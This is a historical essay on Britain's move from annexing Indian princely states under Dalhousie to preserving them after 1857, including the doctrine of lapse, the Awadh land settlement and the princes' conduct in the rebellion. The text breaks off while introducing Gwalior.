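# Britain's shift from annexing Indian princely states to preserving them after 1857

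## The princely states and British power over them before 1848

The princely states of India, which officials of the time called native states, had their own hereditary rulers but were subordinate to the British. They lay alongside British India, the provinces that the British governed directly. British policy towards the states reversed in the mid-nineteenth century. Between 1848 and 1856 the East India Company, a London trading corporation that had become the ruling power in India, annexed a series of states and put its own officials in charge. In 1857 a large part of the Company's Indian army rebelled. The British Crown took over the Company's government the next year, renounced further annexation and guaranteed the princes' successions. Several hundred states survived until the British left in 1947.

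The Crown inherited a relationship with the princely states that the East India Company had been building through treaties since the 1750s. Much of that relationship outlived the shift from annexing states to preserving them, so the earlier treaties and practices need explaining first.

### What counted as a state

Sir William Lee-Warner, a British official, wrote one of the standard guides to the princely states, first published in 1894. The revised edition, *The Native States of India* (Lee-Warner, 1910), counted as a native state any community with defined boundaries whose ruler exercised any of the powers of internal government in his own right and with British recognition. Even a small share of such power kept a territory outside British India and beyond the ordinary reach of its courts and legislature. No state in the interior could make war or negotiate with another state, so none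 was fully sovereign. Lee-Warner called the states semi-sovereign, drawing on the jurist Sir Henry Maine's view that sovereignty is a bundle of separate rights that different parties can hold.

The princely states varied enormously in size. Hyderabad and Kashmir each covered more than 77,000 square miles, while some two hundred states covered less than ten. The official gazetteer Lee-Warner consulted listed 693 states, but it included Nepal, which ran its own internal affairs, and the Shan states of Burma. Excluding those, he put the total at about 680 states, with 630,068 square miles and some 62,650,000 people. British India covered about 1,098,000 square miles, so the princes held a little over a third of the combined area and between a fifth and a quarter of the population. These figures date from around 1910. The princes held a larger share of the land in 1848, before the great annexations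 of the next eight years. The British recognised 565 states when they left.

Counts of the princely states differ mostly in how they treat the very small ones, and a district in Gujarat called the Mahi Kanta shows how these multiplied. Before British control, the ruler of Baroda sent an army there every year to collect tribute from the local chiefs. In 1820 the Company took over the management of these tributaries. It used the army's lists, and every chief, community or village on them came to count as a state. Neighbours of similar standing who stayed under Baroda lost all their sovereignty. Local inheritance custom then divided the estates among sons, until one petty chiefship, Magona, had twelve shareholders disputing who could try whom. By Lee-Warner's time, only twenty-eight chiefs in this group still held their own courts. British officers judged cases for the rest, but the land remained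 legally foreign under what he called almost a maxim: "Once a Native state, always a Native state."

### The subsidiary alliance

The Company bound many of the larger states to itself by subsidiary alliances. A ruler who signed one accepted British protection and British-commanded troops, paid for the troops, and gave up control of his foreign relations. Hyderabad, a Muslim-ruled state on the Deccan plateau, signed an early version in 1766, and Lord Wellesley, Governor-General from 1798 to 1805, extended the system widely. His best-known treaty, signed at Bassein on 31 December 1802, was with the Peshwa, the nominal head of the Maratha confederacy of western and central India. The Peshwa needed help because another Maratha ruler, Holkar of Indore, had just defeated him in battle.

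The treaty's first term gave the Peshwa a force of six battalions under the Company's control, and in return he ceded territories whose revenue would maintain them. The Company preferred land to cash because, as Lee-Warner explained, its officers did not trust the princes to pay on time. The ruler also lost the land permanently, even if the danger that had prompted the cession passed.

The Peshwa also agreed to submit his quarrels with two neighbours, the Nizam of Hyderabad and the Gaikwar of Baroda, to the Company's arbitration. He would consult the British before opening negotiations with any other power, and if Britain went to war with a European nation, he would dismiss that nation's subjects from his service. This last clause was aimed at the French, whose officers had drilled the infantry of several Indian rulers. Fear of the French influenced British policy throughout these years.

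In return a ruler got protection against attack, and usually an assurance that the Company would leave his internal government alone. The extent of the protection varied by treaty. According to a manuscript essay, *The Marquess Wellesley, K.G., in India, 1798-1805*, the Nizam's treaty of 1798 gave him 6,000 men whom he could not use against revolts over tribute inside his own dominions. A second treaty in 1800 raised the force to 10,000 and removed the restriction. In exchange, the Nizam gave up all the territory he had won a year earlier, when he and the British divided the lands of the defeated Sultan of Mysore, and agreed to let the Company settle his disputes. Wellesley (1804), in *Part Second of Appendix to the Notes Relative to the Late Transactions*, told the Company's directors that the Peshwa's treaty, signed at Bassein, was materially the same as an offer of 1800, which he had copied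 from the Nizam's treaty of that year.

Even Lee-Warner, who was not hostile to the arrangement, admitted that the troops were a mixed blessing. Rulers saw them as a threat to their independence, while their subjects saw them as a force that might put down any revolt against bad government. Invasion and rebellion had always been the two checks on an Indian ruler, and the alliance weakened both. Much of the later argument about British interference starts from the loss of these checks.

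Many states never signed a treaty of this kind. Some had only short engagements, and others had no agreement at all. The Raja of Pudukkottai, who held 1,101 square miles in the south, had no treaty or engagement proving his status before 1862, and his position rested on long custom.

### The men who decided, and the man on the spot

The Governor-General at Calcutta, who was also called Viceroy after 1858, initiated policy towards the states. He answered to the Court of Directors, the Company's governing board in London. The directors answered to the King's ministers, who dealt with confidential Indian business through a small Secret Committee of directors. Parliament had tried to limit who could make treaties. A statute of the early 1770s required the Company's other governments in India to get the consent of the Governor-General and his council before making a treaty. An act of 1793 barred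 the Governor-General from declaring war, or signing a treaty of war or guarantee, without express orders from London, except in specified cases.

London could reverse a Governor-General's policy or replace him with a successor who had other instructions, but it could seldom stop him in time, because letters took months by sea and the exceptions to its control were broad. In December 1803 Governor-General Wellesley wrote to the directors and to the prime minister, Henry Addington, to justify a war against two Maratha rulers whose armies his generals had already defeated. He pointed out that the Secret Committee had approved the principles of the Bassein treaty beforehand, and he asked the directors to declare the war just without waiting for the final peace.

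Britain exercised its power at a ruler's court through the Resident, a political officer stationed there by the Governor-General's government. Smaller states shared an officer, who often had the title of political agent. Under the early treaties, the two sides had exchanged agents as equals might. Once a ruler had surrendered the right to negotiate, his own agent had little left to do, and the British agent became his only official channel to the outside world. Lee-Warner listed the British officer's duties as arbitrating between states, deciding urgent questions of succession, and, in rare cases, taking part in the administration. Some states, including Kolhapur, had to pay part or all of the cost of their British officer.

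Fraser (1865), in *Our Faithful Ally, the Nizam*, described the Resident's work in Hyderabad, where his father, General Fraser, held the post in the 1840s. The General kept pressing the Nizam to appoint a responsible minister and reform abuses. In 1847 he made a show of military force to protect the Nizam from the Nizam's own turbulent soldiers. His son presented this as wise foresight, and perhaps it was. It also shows that a Resident's advice was hard to refuse because he had troops, even if his formal powers were slight.

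### "Absolute" rulers

British supremacy over the states was called paramountcy, and nobody ever fully defined it. Lee-Warner thought its extent was "wisely left undefined". Sir George Campbell wrote in 1852 that it was "impossible to give any definite explanation of what things we do meddle with".

A treaty that seemed to guarantee a ruler's independence could also provide for British intervention in his state. In its 1819 treaty with the Rao, or ruler, of Kutch in western India, the Company promised that it would "exercise no authority over the domestic concerns of the Rao" and that he and his successors would be "absolute masters of their territory". But under the next clause, the British would reorganise the Rao's army, hold the state's spending within its resources, and see to "the correction of any abuses which may operate oppressively on the inhabitants". Little domestic business seems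 to fall outside that list. Lee-Warner commented that the Company gave with one hand and took away with the other, and that people in those days wrote such phrases loosely and understood them more loosely still.

Other states faced the same contradiction between promised autonomy and British control, though Kutch was unusual in having both on a single page. The British promised the Maharaja of Jodhpur absolute rule in 1818, but intervened in 1824 on behalf of nobles he had exiled and again in 1839 to secure better government. The Raja of Satara would "ultimately" manage his whole country, provided that he always attended to the political agent's advice. Kashmir passed to its Maharaja in 1846 "in independent charge", but less than two years later the Governor-General warned him that the British would not be "the blind instrument of a ruler's injustice towards his people". A promise of non-interference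 could also harm the prince it was meant to protect. The Company had promised Holkar that none of its officers would ever interfere in his internal affairs, and when he asked for help against rebels in 1835, it refused on the grounds that his administration was not its concern.

The princes' obligations depended on how officials interpreted the treaties as well as on the loose drafting. According to Lee-Warner, officials gave usage more weight than the written text where the two conflicted, so each act of interference became a precedent for the next. They also read the treaties as one body. An 1844 treaty limited Gwalior's army on the ground that the British were bound to defend the state and that a larger force alarmed its neighbours. Lee-Warner took this as a principle for every state in similar circumstances, including those that had signed nothing of the sort. In most disputes the British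 government made the final decision, even though it was a party to them. A prince therefore could not tell from his own treaty alone what he owed. Lee-Warner defended the arrangement as flexible and generous, and his examples do include restraint, but they also show that the British, as the stronger side, decided what the treaties meant.

### Heirs by adoption

A princely state was most vulnerable when its ruler died. Under Hindu custom, a son performed his father's funeral rites and kept up the offerings to the family's dead. A man without a son could therefore adopt one, usually from among his kin, and in many places his widow could adopt one for him after his death. The adopted boy legally became his son, with the same rites to perform and the same claim to inherit as a son by birth.

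For a ruler there was the throne to think of as well. Hindu law, as Lee-Warner described it, treated a kingdom differently from private property. Brothers might divide a family's fields, but the realm was indivisible and the ruler could not give it away. It had to pass whole to one person, and in most Hindu dynasties that meant a male heir. A few communities, such as the Kathis of Gujarat, did divide their lands equally, and their states crumbled into the kind of fragments found in the Mahi Kanta. Elsewhere a sonless ruler who failed to adopt left his throne to be fought over by cousins. (Islamic law gives an adopted child no such right of inheritance, so Muslim dynasties settled the matter by other rules.)

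Hindu dynasties without a natural heir ordinarily continued through adoption. This became a political question because the British claimed a say in adoptions, and later claimed that a dependent state without a natural heir passed to them unless they had sanctioned the adoption.

### From ring-fence to isolation

Lee-Warner divided the history of British relations with the princely states into three periods. In the first, up to 1813, the Company tried to keep its alliances within a "ring-fence" around its own territory. After Wellesley left India, his successors sharply reduced the Company's commitments. They agreed in November 1805 to make no treaties with Udaipur, Jodhpur and other states of Rajputana, in the north-west, and they refused requests for protection from Bikaner and Bhopal. In a treaty with Holkar the following month, printed in The Gazette, the British government's official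 journal, the Company promised to have "no Concern" with his family's old possessions in three regions.

Lee-Warner called the second period, from 1814 to 1857, one of subordinate isolation. Territory outside British protection had become a refuge for the Pindaris, bands of mounted raiders. Lord Hastings, Governor-General from 1813, concluded that no state could safely stay outside the British system, and he brought in scores of them. The Peshwa, Wellesley's ally of 1802, lost his sovereignty in 1818. In the treaties, "subordinate co-operation" replaced phrases such as "mutual alliance", and the states could no longer deal even with one another except through the British. Lee-Warner called the third period, after 1857, one of union between the states and the Empire.

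Lee-Warner's scheme is useful, but it reflects an official's view. He believed that the Company had expanded against its will and had followed a "resolute policy of avoiding annexation". Yet his own account records the annexation of Sind in 1843, and Wellesley told the directors that he had been working assiduously for a closer alliance with the Peshwa since 1798, four years before the defeat that made the Peshwa sign. The directors, who had to pay for the wars, may have been reluctant to expand, but that is a poor description of Wellesley.

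Lee-Warner is more convincing on the weakness of the middle period. The British had taken away a ruler's power to harm his neighbours and made him safer from his enemies, while professing to leave his internal government alone. If he governed badly, they had no settled way of correcting him short of force. They could protest and wait to see whether the disorder would end on its own. After that, their own doctrine left only war or annexation, which Lee-Warner called the "safety-valve" of the whole policy.

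## How states were annexed under Dalhousie, and whether this caused the rebellion

Lord Dalhousie took office as Governor-General in January 1848, aged thirty-five. He had served at the Board of Trade in London but had never worked in India. By the time he left in 1856, the East India Company had conquered the Punjab and Lower Burma and absorbed several states with which it was at peace. It annexed these states on two grounds. The first was its claim to dependent states whose rulers had no natural heir, which became known as lapse. The second was bad government, the reason it gave for removing the king of Awadh, a large kingdom on the northern plain.

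### How a state lapsed

A lapse began when a Hindu ruler died without a son. Usually he had adopted a boy in his last days, and the Resident reported the adoption to his superiors. The Governor-General and his council at Calcutta then classified the state. If it was an old state that had merely accepted British protection, the adopted boy succeeded. If the British had created the state or granted it to the ruling family, they classed it as dependent, and the adoption needed their consent. When they refused, the boy still inherited the ruler's private property, but the throne was vacant and the Company took the territory. The directors in London made the final decision.

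Satara, in the hills of western India, was Dalhousie's first case. Lord Hastings had created the state in 1819 from the defeated Peshwa's lands, for the descendants of Shivaji, the founder of Maratha power. The treaty granted it in perpetual sovereignty to the raja and his "heirs and successors". The British deposed that raja in 1839 and enthroned his brother, who repeatedly asked for permission to adopt an heir. The Resident replied that he had no power to give it. The brother died on 5 April 1848. Two hours before his death, his attendants brought in a boy he had not previously considered, and he adopted the boy with full ceremony and a royal salute.

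*Lord Dalhousie's Administration*, a chapter in a British history written in the 1860s, describes the argument that followed. The chapter sides with Dalhousie but reports his opponents' views at some length. The main opponent was Sir George Clerk, the Governor of Bombay, who wrote within a week of the death that the British should recognise the boy. He thought "heirs and successors" ordinarily meant anyone who could succeed under the customs of the people concerned, which included adopted sons. He conceded that custom required the superior power to sanction an adoption, and remarked that earlier governments had used this to raise money. But he doubted that a right to sanction adoptions included a right to forbid them. He added that if refusal was unjust, there was no point in asking whether annexation would be useful.

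Clerk left office a few weeks later, and the rest of the Bombay government disagreed with him. One member of its council, Willoughby, wrote the reply that Dalhousie came to regard as the textbook on the subject. Willoughby argued that Satara had been a free gift, and that the treaty did not entitle a raja without a natural heir to create one. Even if it did, the British had to confirm the heir, under a custom so old that it had the force of law. Willoughby took the late raja's repeated requests as evidence that he had known this. On policy, Willoughby admitted that people who saw the states as safety valves for the discontented would want to re-create Satara, but he thought the British should extend their rule on every fair occasion.

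Dalhousie knew nothing of the subject and sent for the precedents. He found that the directors had earlier told their officials that consent to adoptions "should be the exception, and not the rule". They had refused it to the chiefs of Mandavi and Colaba, whose lands the Company annexed, and had granted it to the chief of Sangli as a reward for loyalty. But many other precedents favoured adoption. The House of Commons' *East India* (1850), a collection of official letters, covers successions by adoption since 1820 in Gwalior, Indore, Dhar and Datia, as well as the two refusals. These four were allied states and could be distinguished from a state the British had created, such as Satara. However, this distinction was already weakening. In 1844 Dalhousie's predecessor, Lord Hardinge, had told the new Holkar of Indore that only his biological sons, not adopted heirs, could inherit his throne.

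Dalhousie concluded that the British had an absolute right to grant or refuse the succession in Satara because they had created the state. He thought small states lying between British districts could be a nuisance but never a source of strength. He argued that annexing Satara would give the army continuous communications, add to the revenue and bring a large tract under uniform administration. He also believed that its people would be better off under British rule than under an unknown boy chosen almost at random. He concluded more generally that the government should drop any claim open to the slightest doubt, but that where its right was clear, it was bound to "take that which is justly and legally its due".

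Clerk had asked London for fixed principles on adoption, and the directors set them out on 24 January 1849. They ruled that "a dependent principality like that of Satara" could not pass to an adopted heir without British consent, that they had never promised to consent, and that refusing best served their interests. They assumed that they had the power to refuse, which Clerk had disputed. The raja's family kept property worth up to 1.6 million rupees and received a pension of 100,000 rupees a year.

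### Nagpur, Jhansi and Karauli

The rule's next major tests came nearly five years later, when the rajas of Jhansi and Nagpur died in November and December 1853.

Nagpur, in central India, was the larger state. The British took it after its raja turned against the Company in 1817, and Hastings restored it to the family the following year. The last raja left no son and had adopted nobody, and he had strongly resisted the subject when the Resident raised it over two years. His widow could have adopted without instructions from him but, according to *Lord Dalhousie's Administration*, showed no wish to. Dalhousie therefore argued that there was no adoption to refuse, and that the British should decide on policy grounds alone whether to give the state away a second time.

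In arguing that annexing Nagpur was good policy, Dalhousie compared British rule there with the raja's. A British officer named Jenkins had run Nagpur during the raja's minority, and several Residents reported that the people remembered those years with affection. The raja had drunk heavily and sold justice to the highest bidder. Dalhousie declared that he would not have proposed annexation unless he believed it would benefit the inhabitants. He then listed its other advantages: cotton fields for England, a railway to carry the crop to Bombay, a direct line of communication between Bombay and Calcutta, and British territory all round the Nizam of Hyderabad. These advantages were so large that it is hard to know how much weight to give his declaration. The evidence about popular feeling came from British officers, although some who opposed annexation still reported that most people would welcome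 it.

Colonel Low, a member of the Governor-General's council with thirty years' experience at Indian courts, opposed annexing Nagpur. He argued that the treaty did not limit the succession, so the family and the leading men of Nagpur should settle it by their own customs. He granted that the British would govern ordinary people better, but said the men of rank would be less contented. He also reported that the conquest of Sind, the attack on Gwalior and the annexation of Satara had already shaken the confidence of Indian allies, and warned that annexing Nagpur would make them dread what might happen at their own deaths. The directors sided with Dalhousie. Officials then sent the dynasty's jewels to Calcutta for auction, and even an admirer of Dalhousie thought the sale had disgusted the Indian public. The proceeds went into a fund for the family.

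Jhansi was a small state in Bundelkhand, south of the Ganges plain. Its ruling family had governed under the Peshwa, and in 1817, when his rights there passed to the Company, the British made the family's position hereditary. In 1835 a raja adopted a son the day before he died, and Sir Charles Metcalfe, a British governor usually friendly to the princes, refused to let the boy succeed. Metcalfe held that a power that granted land to a subject could limit the grant to natural heirs. In 1853 Raja Gangadhar Rao also adopted a boy on his deathbed, and his widow, the Rani, claimed the throne for the child.

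Dalhousie followed Metcalfe and refused. He said openly that Jhansi was small and had little revenue, and that the British would gain no practical advantage from owning it except better administration in the surrounding region. This time Low agreed with him. Low wrote that the rulers of Jhansi "were never sovereigns", only subjects of the Peshwa and then of the Company.

Karauli, an old Rajput state in the north-west, showed the weakness of the classification. Its raja adopted a son shortly before he died in the early 1850s. Low, then Resident, recommended recognition. Sir Frederick Currie, a member of the council, agreed, arguing that the Rajput principalities were ancient while Satara was "the offspring of our gratuitous benevolence". Dalhousie set out both sides and found the arguments for lapse stronger, since British supremacy over Karauli dated from 1817, but he left the decision to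 London. The directors answered that their ruling of 1849 applied to dependent principalities, not to Karauli, which was a "protected ally".

*Lord Dalhousie's Administration* presents the Karauli case as proof of Dalhousie's fairness, and he did refer the case instead of acting on his own opinion. But it also claims that a few words from a Resident would have calmed any independent prince who feared lapse. Dalhousie himself had just wrongly classed Karauli as a state subject to lapse, so a prince who had heard about the case had reason to worry about how the next Governor-General would class his own state.

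### Awadh: annexation for misgovernment

Awadh was an old ally, and its king had sons. The British case against him rested on a treaty of 1801, in which the ruler at the time gave up a large part of his territory. He promised to set up a system of government in the rest that would make his subjects prosper, and to follow the Resident's advice. The Company promised to defend him against all enemies, foreign and domestic. Awadh still covered nearly 24,000 square miles and had about five million people.

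The second chapter on *Lord Dalhousie's Administration* lists the warnings that followed. In 1831 Lord William Bentinck, then Governor-General, told the king in person and in writing that the Company would take over his government unless he reformed it. The directors authorised him to do so. In 1837 his successor, Lord Auckland, pressed a new treaty on the king. It allowed British officers to take charge of badly governed districts, but the king would receive the surplus revenue and eventually get the districts back. The directors disallowed the treaty. Auckland told the king only that he need not pay for the extra troops it required, not that the directors had rejected all of it. This mattered in 1856 because the 1837 treaty would have let the British govern in the king's name for a time. The treaty of 1801 bound him to govern well through his own officers, but it gave the Company no express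 right to take his place if he failed.

Hardinge gave the king two more years in 1847. Colonel Sleeman became Resident soon afterwards and toured the country. He described an army of 70,000 men who were paid late and stripped the roofs from villages for fuel. Landholders held 246 forts with 476 guns, and officials bought their posts and recovered the price by extortion. Sleeman was known as a friend of the Indian states, but he advised the Company to take over the administration and provide for the royal family. General Outram, who succeeded him in 1854 and held similar views about the states, reported that nothing had improved or was likely to.

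In 1855 Dalhousie recommended a milder course for Awadh than his reputation suggests. He wrote that its kings had always been loyal and that the British should lower the king's dignity no more than necessary. He advised against declaring the province British territory. The king would keep his throne and receive a stipend, while the Company permanently took over the whole civil and military administration. Sleeman had wanted to spend all the surplus revenue on the royal family and people of Awadh, but Dalhousie wanted part of it for the rest of India. His council agreed that the Company must take over the government but disagreed on whether the king should keep his sovereignty. After two months the directors, the ministers' Board of Control and the Cabinet chose outright annexation.

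Outram took a treaty of surrender to the king, Wajid Ali Shah. The king wept, placed his turban in Outram's hands and refused to sign. The British annexed Awadh by proclamation on 7 February 1856.

Dalhousie's private letters sound more eager to annex Awadh than his official advice. In an Oxford thesis, *The Rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58*, Mukherjee (1980) quoted an 1851 letter in which Dalhousie called Awadh "a cherry which will drop into our mouths some day". In May 1855 he wrote that he would not mind overthrowing its government as a "parting coup". The day after the annexation he noted that the Queen had gained five million subjects and £1.3 million in revenue. These letters contradict his official minute less than they seem to, because the minute proposed taking everything from the king except his title. London overruled him mainly by removing the title as well.

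Dalhousie's defenders and critics also disagreed about who was responsible for the misgovernment. The Duke of Argyll, a member of the Cabinet that decided on annexation, held that British interference had in no way caused the Awadh government's vices. Mukherjee argued that the alliance with the British had helped to produce them. The rulers had come to rely on British troops to control powerful landholders, and after 1830 the British withdrew that support while still demanding reform. Trade under the Company's control had also drained the kingdom's resources. Dalhousie's own minute supports part of this argument. He wrote that the people would have freed themselves long ago if British troops had not protected the throne, and that the British were heavily responsible for what the people had suffered.

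### Was there a policy of annexation?

Hunter, in *The Marquess of Dalhousie* (1890), listed the territories that Dalhousie conquered or annexed. With a few small tracts left out, and two titular dynasties that ended in 1855 added, the acquisitions were these:

| Year | Territory | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1848 | Satara | Lapse; London confirmed it in January 1849 |
| 1849 | Punjab | Conquest, after the second Sikh war |
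| 1849 | Jaitpur and Sambalpur | Lapse |
| 1850 | Outlying districts of Sikkim | Penalty; the state itself continued |
| 1850 | Baghat, in the Himalayan foothills | Lapse |
| 1852 | Lower Burma | Conquest |
| 1852 | Udaipur, in central India (not the Rajput state) | Lapse |
| 1853 | Berar | The Nizam handed over its management to pay for troops and kept nominal sovereignty |
| 1854 | Jhansi | Lapse; British refused the adopted heir |
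| 1854 | Nagpur | Lapse; the raja had adopted nobody |
| 1855 | Carnatic and Tanjore | End of royal titles; the families no longer governed |
| 1856 | Awadh | Misgovernment |

One critic compared these annexations to "brigands counting out their spoil in a wood". Argyll, in *India under Dalhousie and Canning* (1865), replied that no Governor-General had ever acted on a policy of annexation, although all of them had annexed. His example was the Punjab. After the first Sikh war, Hardinge had preserved the Sikh kingdom, with a British Resident governing in the name of its child ruler. Dalhousie approved of this arrangement and arrived in India opposed to acquiring more territory, but the Sikhs rose in 1848. According to Argyll, their chiefs saw the arrangement as a usurper's usual trick of seizing a king and plundering in his name. Dalhousie annexed the country in March 1849 because he believed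 every alternative had failed.

Argyll shared responsibility for the decision he was defending, but his account of the Punjab is persuasive. His argument is weaker for the lapses. In his minute on Satara, Dalhousie stated a general rule and called it a duty, and he applied it for the rest of his term. Hunter, broadly an admirer, wrote of Dalhousie's "systematic action" towards the states and of his belief that ruling through "sham royalties" brought misery to their people. Dalhousie inherited the claim of lapse from the directors, as his defenders said, but he used it more often than anyone before him and seems to have believed in it.

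### How annexation could have led to revolt

The rebellion began in May 1857, fifteen months after the annexation of Awadh, among the sepoys, the Indian soldiers of the Bengal Army, the largest of the Company's three armies. It spread across the northern plain and lasted longest in Awadh. Hunter wrote that once Dalhousie had gone, his measures "had their reaction in the Mutiny". Testing this claim requires establishing whom annexation harmed and whether those people rebelled.

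Awadh supplied much of the Bengal Army. *Lord Dalhousie's Administration* puts the number of Awadh men in the army at 40,000 and reports the Resident's estimate that their relatives made up a tenth of the kingdom's population. Families had a practical reason to enlist a son, because a sepoy could send a complaint about his home village through his commanding officer to the Resident, who would press the king's officials for redress. After the annexation, British officers governed everyone in Awadh, so this access would have lost most of its value. The soldiers also came from the villages that the new government was about to reorganise.

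That reorganisation was the revenue settlement of 1856, which fixed who would pay the land tax for each village and how much. Under the kings, most villages had belonged to the estates of taluqdars, large landholders who collected the revenue, kept armed followers and lived in mud forts. Mukherjee wrote that taluqdars and peasants depended on each other. The taluqdar took a share of the harvest and needed men to fight for him, and the peasants needed protection and help in bad years. Both sides therefore had reasons to keep the arrangement, though Mukherjee did not claim it was gentle.

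British instructions dated 4 February 1856, three days before the annexation, required officers to settle village by village with the people actually in possession of the land, for three years from May. The instructions were also based on the assumption that landholding in Awadh was the same as in the neighbouring North-Western Provinces, where influential officials regarded taluqdars as intruders between the cultivator and the state. Officers therefore invited older claims. Some divisions limited these to twelve years and others set no limit. Major Barrow, who made the settlement in one district, later recalled restoring people whose families had been out of possession for more than fifty years. In his district one taluqdar lost an estate that his family had held for eighty or ninety years.

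By Mukherjee's calculation, the taluqdars' share of the villages fell from about 67 to 38 per cent. The losses varied widely between districts:

| District | Villages under taluqdars before annexation | After the 1856 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Faizabad | 74% | 17% |
| Gonda | 84% | 33% |
| Rae Bareli | 67% | 35% |
| Sultanpur | 63% | 37% |
| Partabgarh | 83% | 45% |
| Bahraich | 95% | 70% |
| All Awadh | 67% | 38% |

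Some of the men who lost the most had their own soldiers. Man Singh, the biggest taluqdar in Faizabad by revenue, kept three of his villages, or six by another account. Hanwant Singh lost 161 of his 292 villages, and Beni Madho, whose main fort stood in eight miles of jungle, lost 119 of his 269. The government also ordered the taluqdars to disarm and pull down their forts.

The settlement could hurt peasants too, although in ten of the twelve districts the total demand was lower than under the last king. Officers worked hastily from unreliable accounts, and they assessed some places heavily. The new demand was 36 per cent above the average collection of the previous five years in Amethi, and 48 per cent above it in Mangalsi, in Faizabad. The British also wanted fixed sums in cash. A landlord who took a share of the crop had shared the loss when it failed, but under a fixed demand the cultivator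 carried that risk himself.

Nearly all the taluqdars of southern Awadh joined the rebellion, and Mukherjee found resistance most concentrated where they and their peasants had been most closely bound. These were also areas of heavy dispossession. The pattern fits his explanation, but it would fit almost as well if the taluqdars' military strength explained the revolt. They had the most forts and followers in southern Awadh, so they could have organised the strongest revolt there whatever their grievances. In Sitapur, a northern district, taluqdars kept most of their villages overall. Mukherjee plausibly surmised that a proud landholder would remember the villages he had lost and take little comfort from a district average.

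People in Lucknow, the capital, had grievances before the rebellion. *Lord Dalhousie's Administration* describes them passing peaceably to their new rulers, with no one fighting for the dynasty. Mukherjee, drawing on Indian chronicles and an Urdu newspaper, described crowds following the exiled king to Kanpur, weavers without customers, and preachers denouncing the Company. One preacher gathered 12,000 men for a rising in September 1856, which the authorities foiled. Lucknow was therefore somewhat less calm in 1856 than it seemed to the British, though the peace held until the army mutinied.

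Jhansi provides the clearest personal link between a lapse and the revolt. The British denied the Rani's adopted son the throne in 1854, and she became one of the best-known leaders of the rebellion. *Lord Dalhousie's Administration* calls the killing of Europeans at Jhansi her revenge for this, but offers no evidence that she ordered it.

Nana Sahib, who led the rebels at Kanpur, had no state for Dalhousie to annex, although he often appears beside the Rani as another victim of lapse. He was the adopted son of the last Peshwa, who had lived on a British pension since his defeat. The handout *Doctrine of Lapse* (2022) explains that the British stopped the pension when the Peshwa died. Nana Sahib's grievance did come from a British refusal to let an adopted son inherit, and he may well have felt it as the Rani felt hers, but it isn't evidence that annexing states caused the revolt.

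### Why annexation cannot be the whole cause

The first outbreak came near Delhi at Meerut, which the British had governed for half a century. Its immediate cause was a dispute about new rifle cartridges, which the sepoys believed were greased with animal fat that would defile them. Mukherjee, who made the strongest case for the importance of the annexation in Awadh, agreed that the revolt started among the soldiers and that fear and panic drove much of their violence. Rural revolts also broke out in the upper and central Doab and in Rohilkhand, areas that had been British for two generations. The historian Eric Stokes, whose essays Mukherjee built on, connected these revolts with land taxes and transfers of land. These grievances were also present in Awadh, but they did not depend on the removal of a king.

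Recently annexed territories did not all respond in the same way either. The Punjab had lost its independence eight years before the rebellion, after two wars, yet it largely stayed on the British side. Argyll pointed out that men who had fought the Company almost to a stalemate in the 1840s served it faithfully in the attack on Delhi. Satara and Nagpur, annexed by lapse like Jhansi, also stayed largely quiet. If losing a dynasty were enough to cause a rebellion, all three should have had large risings.

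Argyll attributed the Punjab's loyalty to good government, but its large garrison may also have deterred rebellion. *Lord Dalhousie's Administration* complains that Awadh had fewer than a tenth as many European troops as the British left in the Punjab after annexing it. The Sikhs also had little reason to join the Bengal sepoys, who had helped to conquer them. Their conduct in 1857 is therefore poor evidence that they had accepted annexation.

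This evidence suggests that annexation played a limited role in the rebellion. It helps to explain why the Bengal Army's mutiny of May 1857 became a general rising in Awadh, but not why the army mutinied. In Awadh, the soldiers' own villages were in upheaval, armed landholders had just lost their estates, and there were few British troops to stop a rising. It is harder to say how much of this was due to taking the kingdom and how much to the land settlement that came with it, because the two were barely three months apart. The British could have left the king on his throne, as Dalhousie advised, and still sent the same officers to make the same settlement.

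Economists have a method that might separate the effect of annexation from the rebellion's other causes. They have used it to study the long-term effects of British rule, as in the research discussed in Basis Point Insight's *Did British Rule Leave Indian Women Better Off in the Long Run?* Simply comparing British districts with princely states is misleading, because the British tended to annex the more productive land. But whether a raja died without a son between 1848 and 1856 was largely a matter of chance, so states whose rulers died this way can be compared with the others almost as if they had been chosen at random.

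The same comparison would be a weak test of whether annexation caused the revolt. Fewer than ten states lapsed, most of them very small, and of the two best-known cases, Jhansi rebelled while Nagpur stayed relatively quiet. Lapse also depended on more than the chance of a ruler dying without a son, because officials decided which states were dependent, as they did in Karauli. The comparison would also leave out Awadh, where the revolt was fiercest, because its king was alive and had heirs.

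## What the princes did in 1857 and the "breakwater" argument

The soldiers who mutinied at Meerut on 10 May 1857 went straight to Delhi and proclaimed the elderly Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, ruler of India. Every prince then had to choose a side or avoid committing himself. Most of the larger states stayed with the British, and several sent troops. Within three years Lord Canning, who had succeeded Dalhousie as Governor-General, was citing the states' conduct as a reason to preserve them, arguing that they had acted as breakwaters against the revolt.

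The breakwater argument depends on what happened inside each state. Many rulers kept their own armies and also paid for a contingent, a separate force under British officers. The ruler, his army and his contingent did not always take the same side.

### The road to Delhi

The British had to retake Delhi with troops from the Punjab, and the road ran through a group of Sikh states south of the river Sutlej. The Company had protected these states since 1809, when it stopped the Sikh kingdom of Lahore from annexing them. Narinder Singh, the Maharaja of Patiala, the largest of these states, marched towards the British base at Ambala as soon as he heard the news from Meerut. His troops, numbering about 5,000, guarded the road at Ambala, Thanesar and Karnal, and he also lent the government money.

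The Raja of Jind reached Karnal by 18 May with some 800 men. He went ahead of the British column to secure the road, and his men fought on 8 June at Badli-ki-Serai, the battle that gave the British the ridge outside Delhi. Nabha's troops held Ludhiana, near the crossing of the Sutlej, and helped escort the siege guns. The Raja of Kapurthala, whose state lay north of the river, helped hold Jalandhar when the sepoys there mutinied in June. In 1858 he led a force into Awadh.

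The British stayed on the ridge until September, and their reinforcements, ammunition and heavy guns came down this road. If the Sikh states had not guarded it, the British would have had to use men from their small besieging army. But most of the men and guns came from the Punjab, which the British governed directly.

Kashmir's help came later. Its Maharaja, Gulab Singh, died that summer, and Dalhousie had predicted that his son Ranbir Singh would then be too busy with rivals in his own family to trouble the British. According to *Special Letters from India*, printed in the London weekly The Leader in February 1858, Ranbir Singh instead advanced five million rupees to the head of the Punjab government and sent 3,500 men to Delhi. The men arrived just in time for the assault of 14 September, but the defenders drove back the column they had joined.

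### Gwalior

Gwalior lay south of Agra on the main road to Bombay. Its Maharaja, Jayaji Rao Sindhia, was in his early twenties. After 1844 he had a small army of his own and paid for a much stronger contingent of about 8,000 men. Many of the contingent's soldiers came from Awadh and the neighbouring districts, like the sepoys of the Bengal Army.

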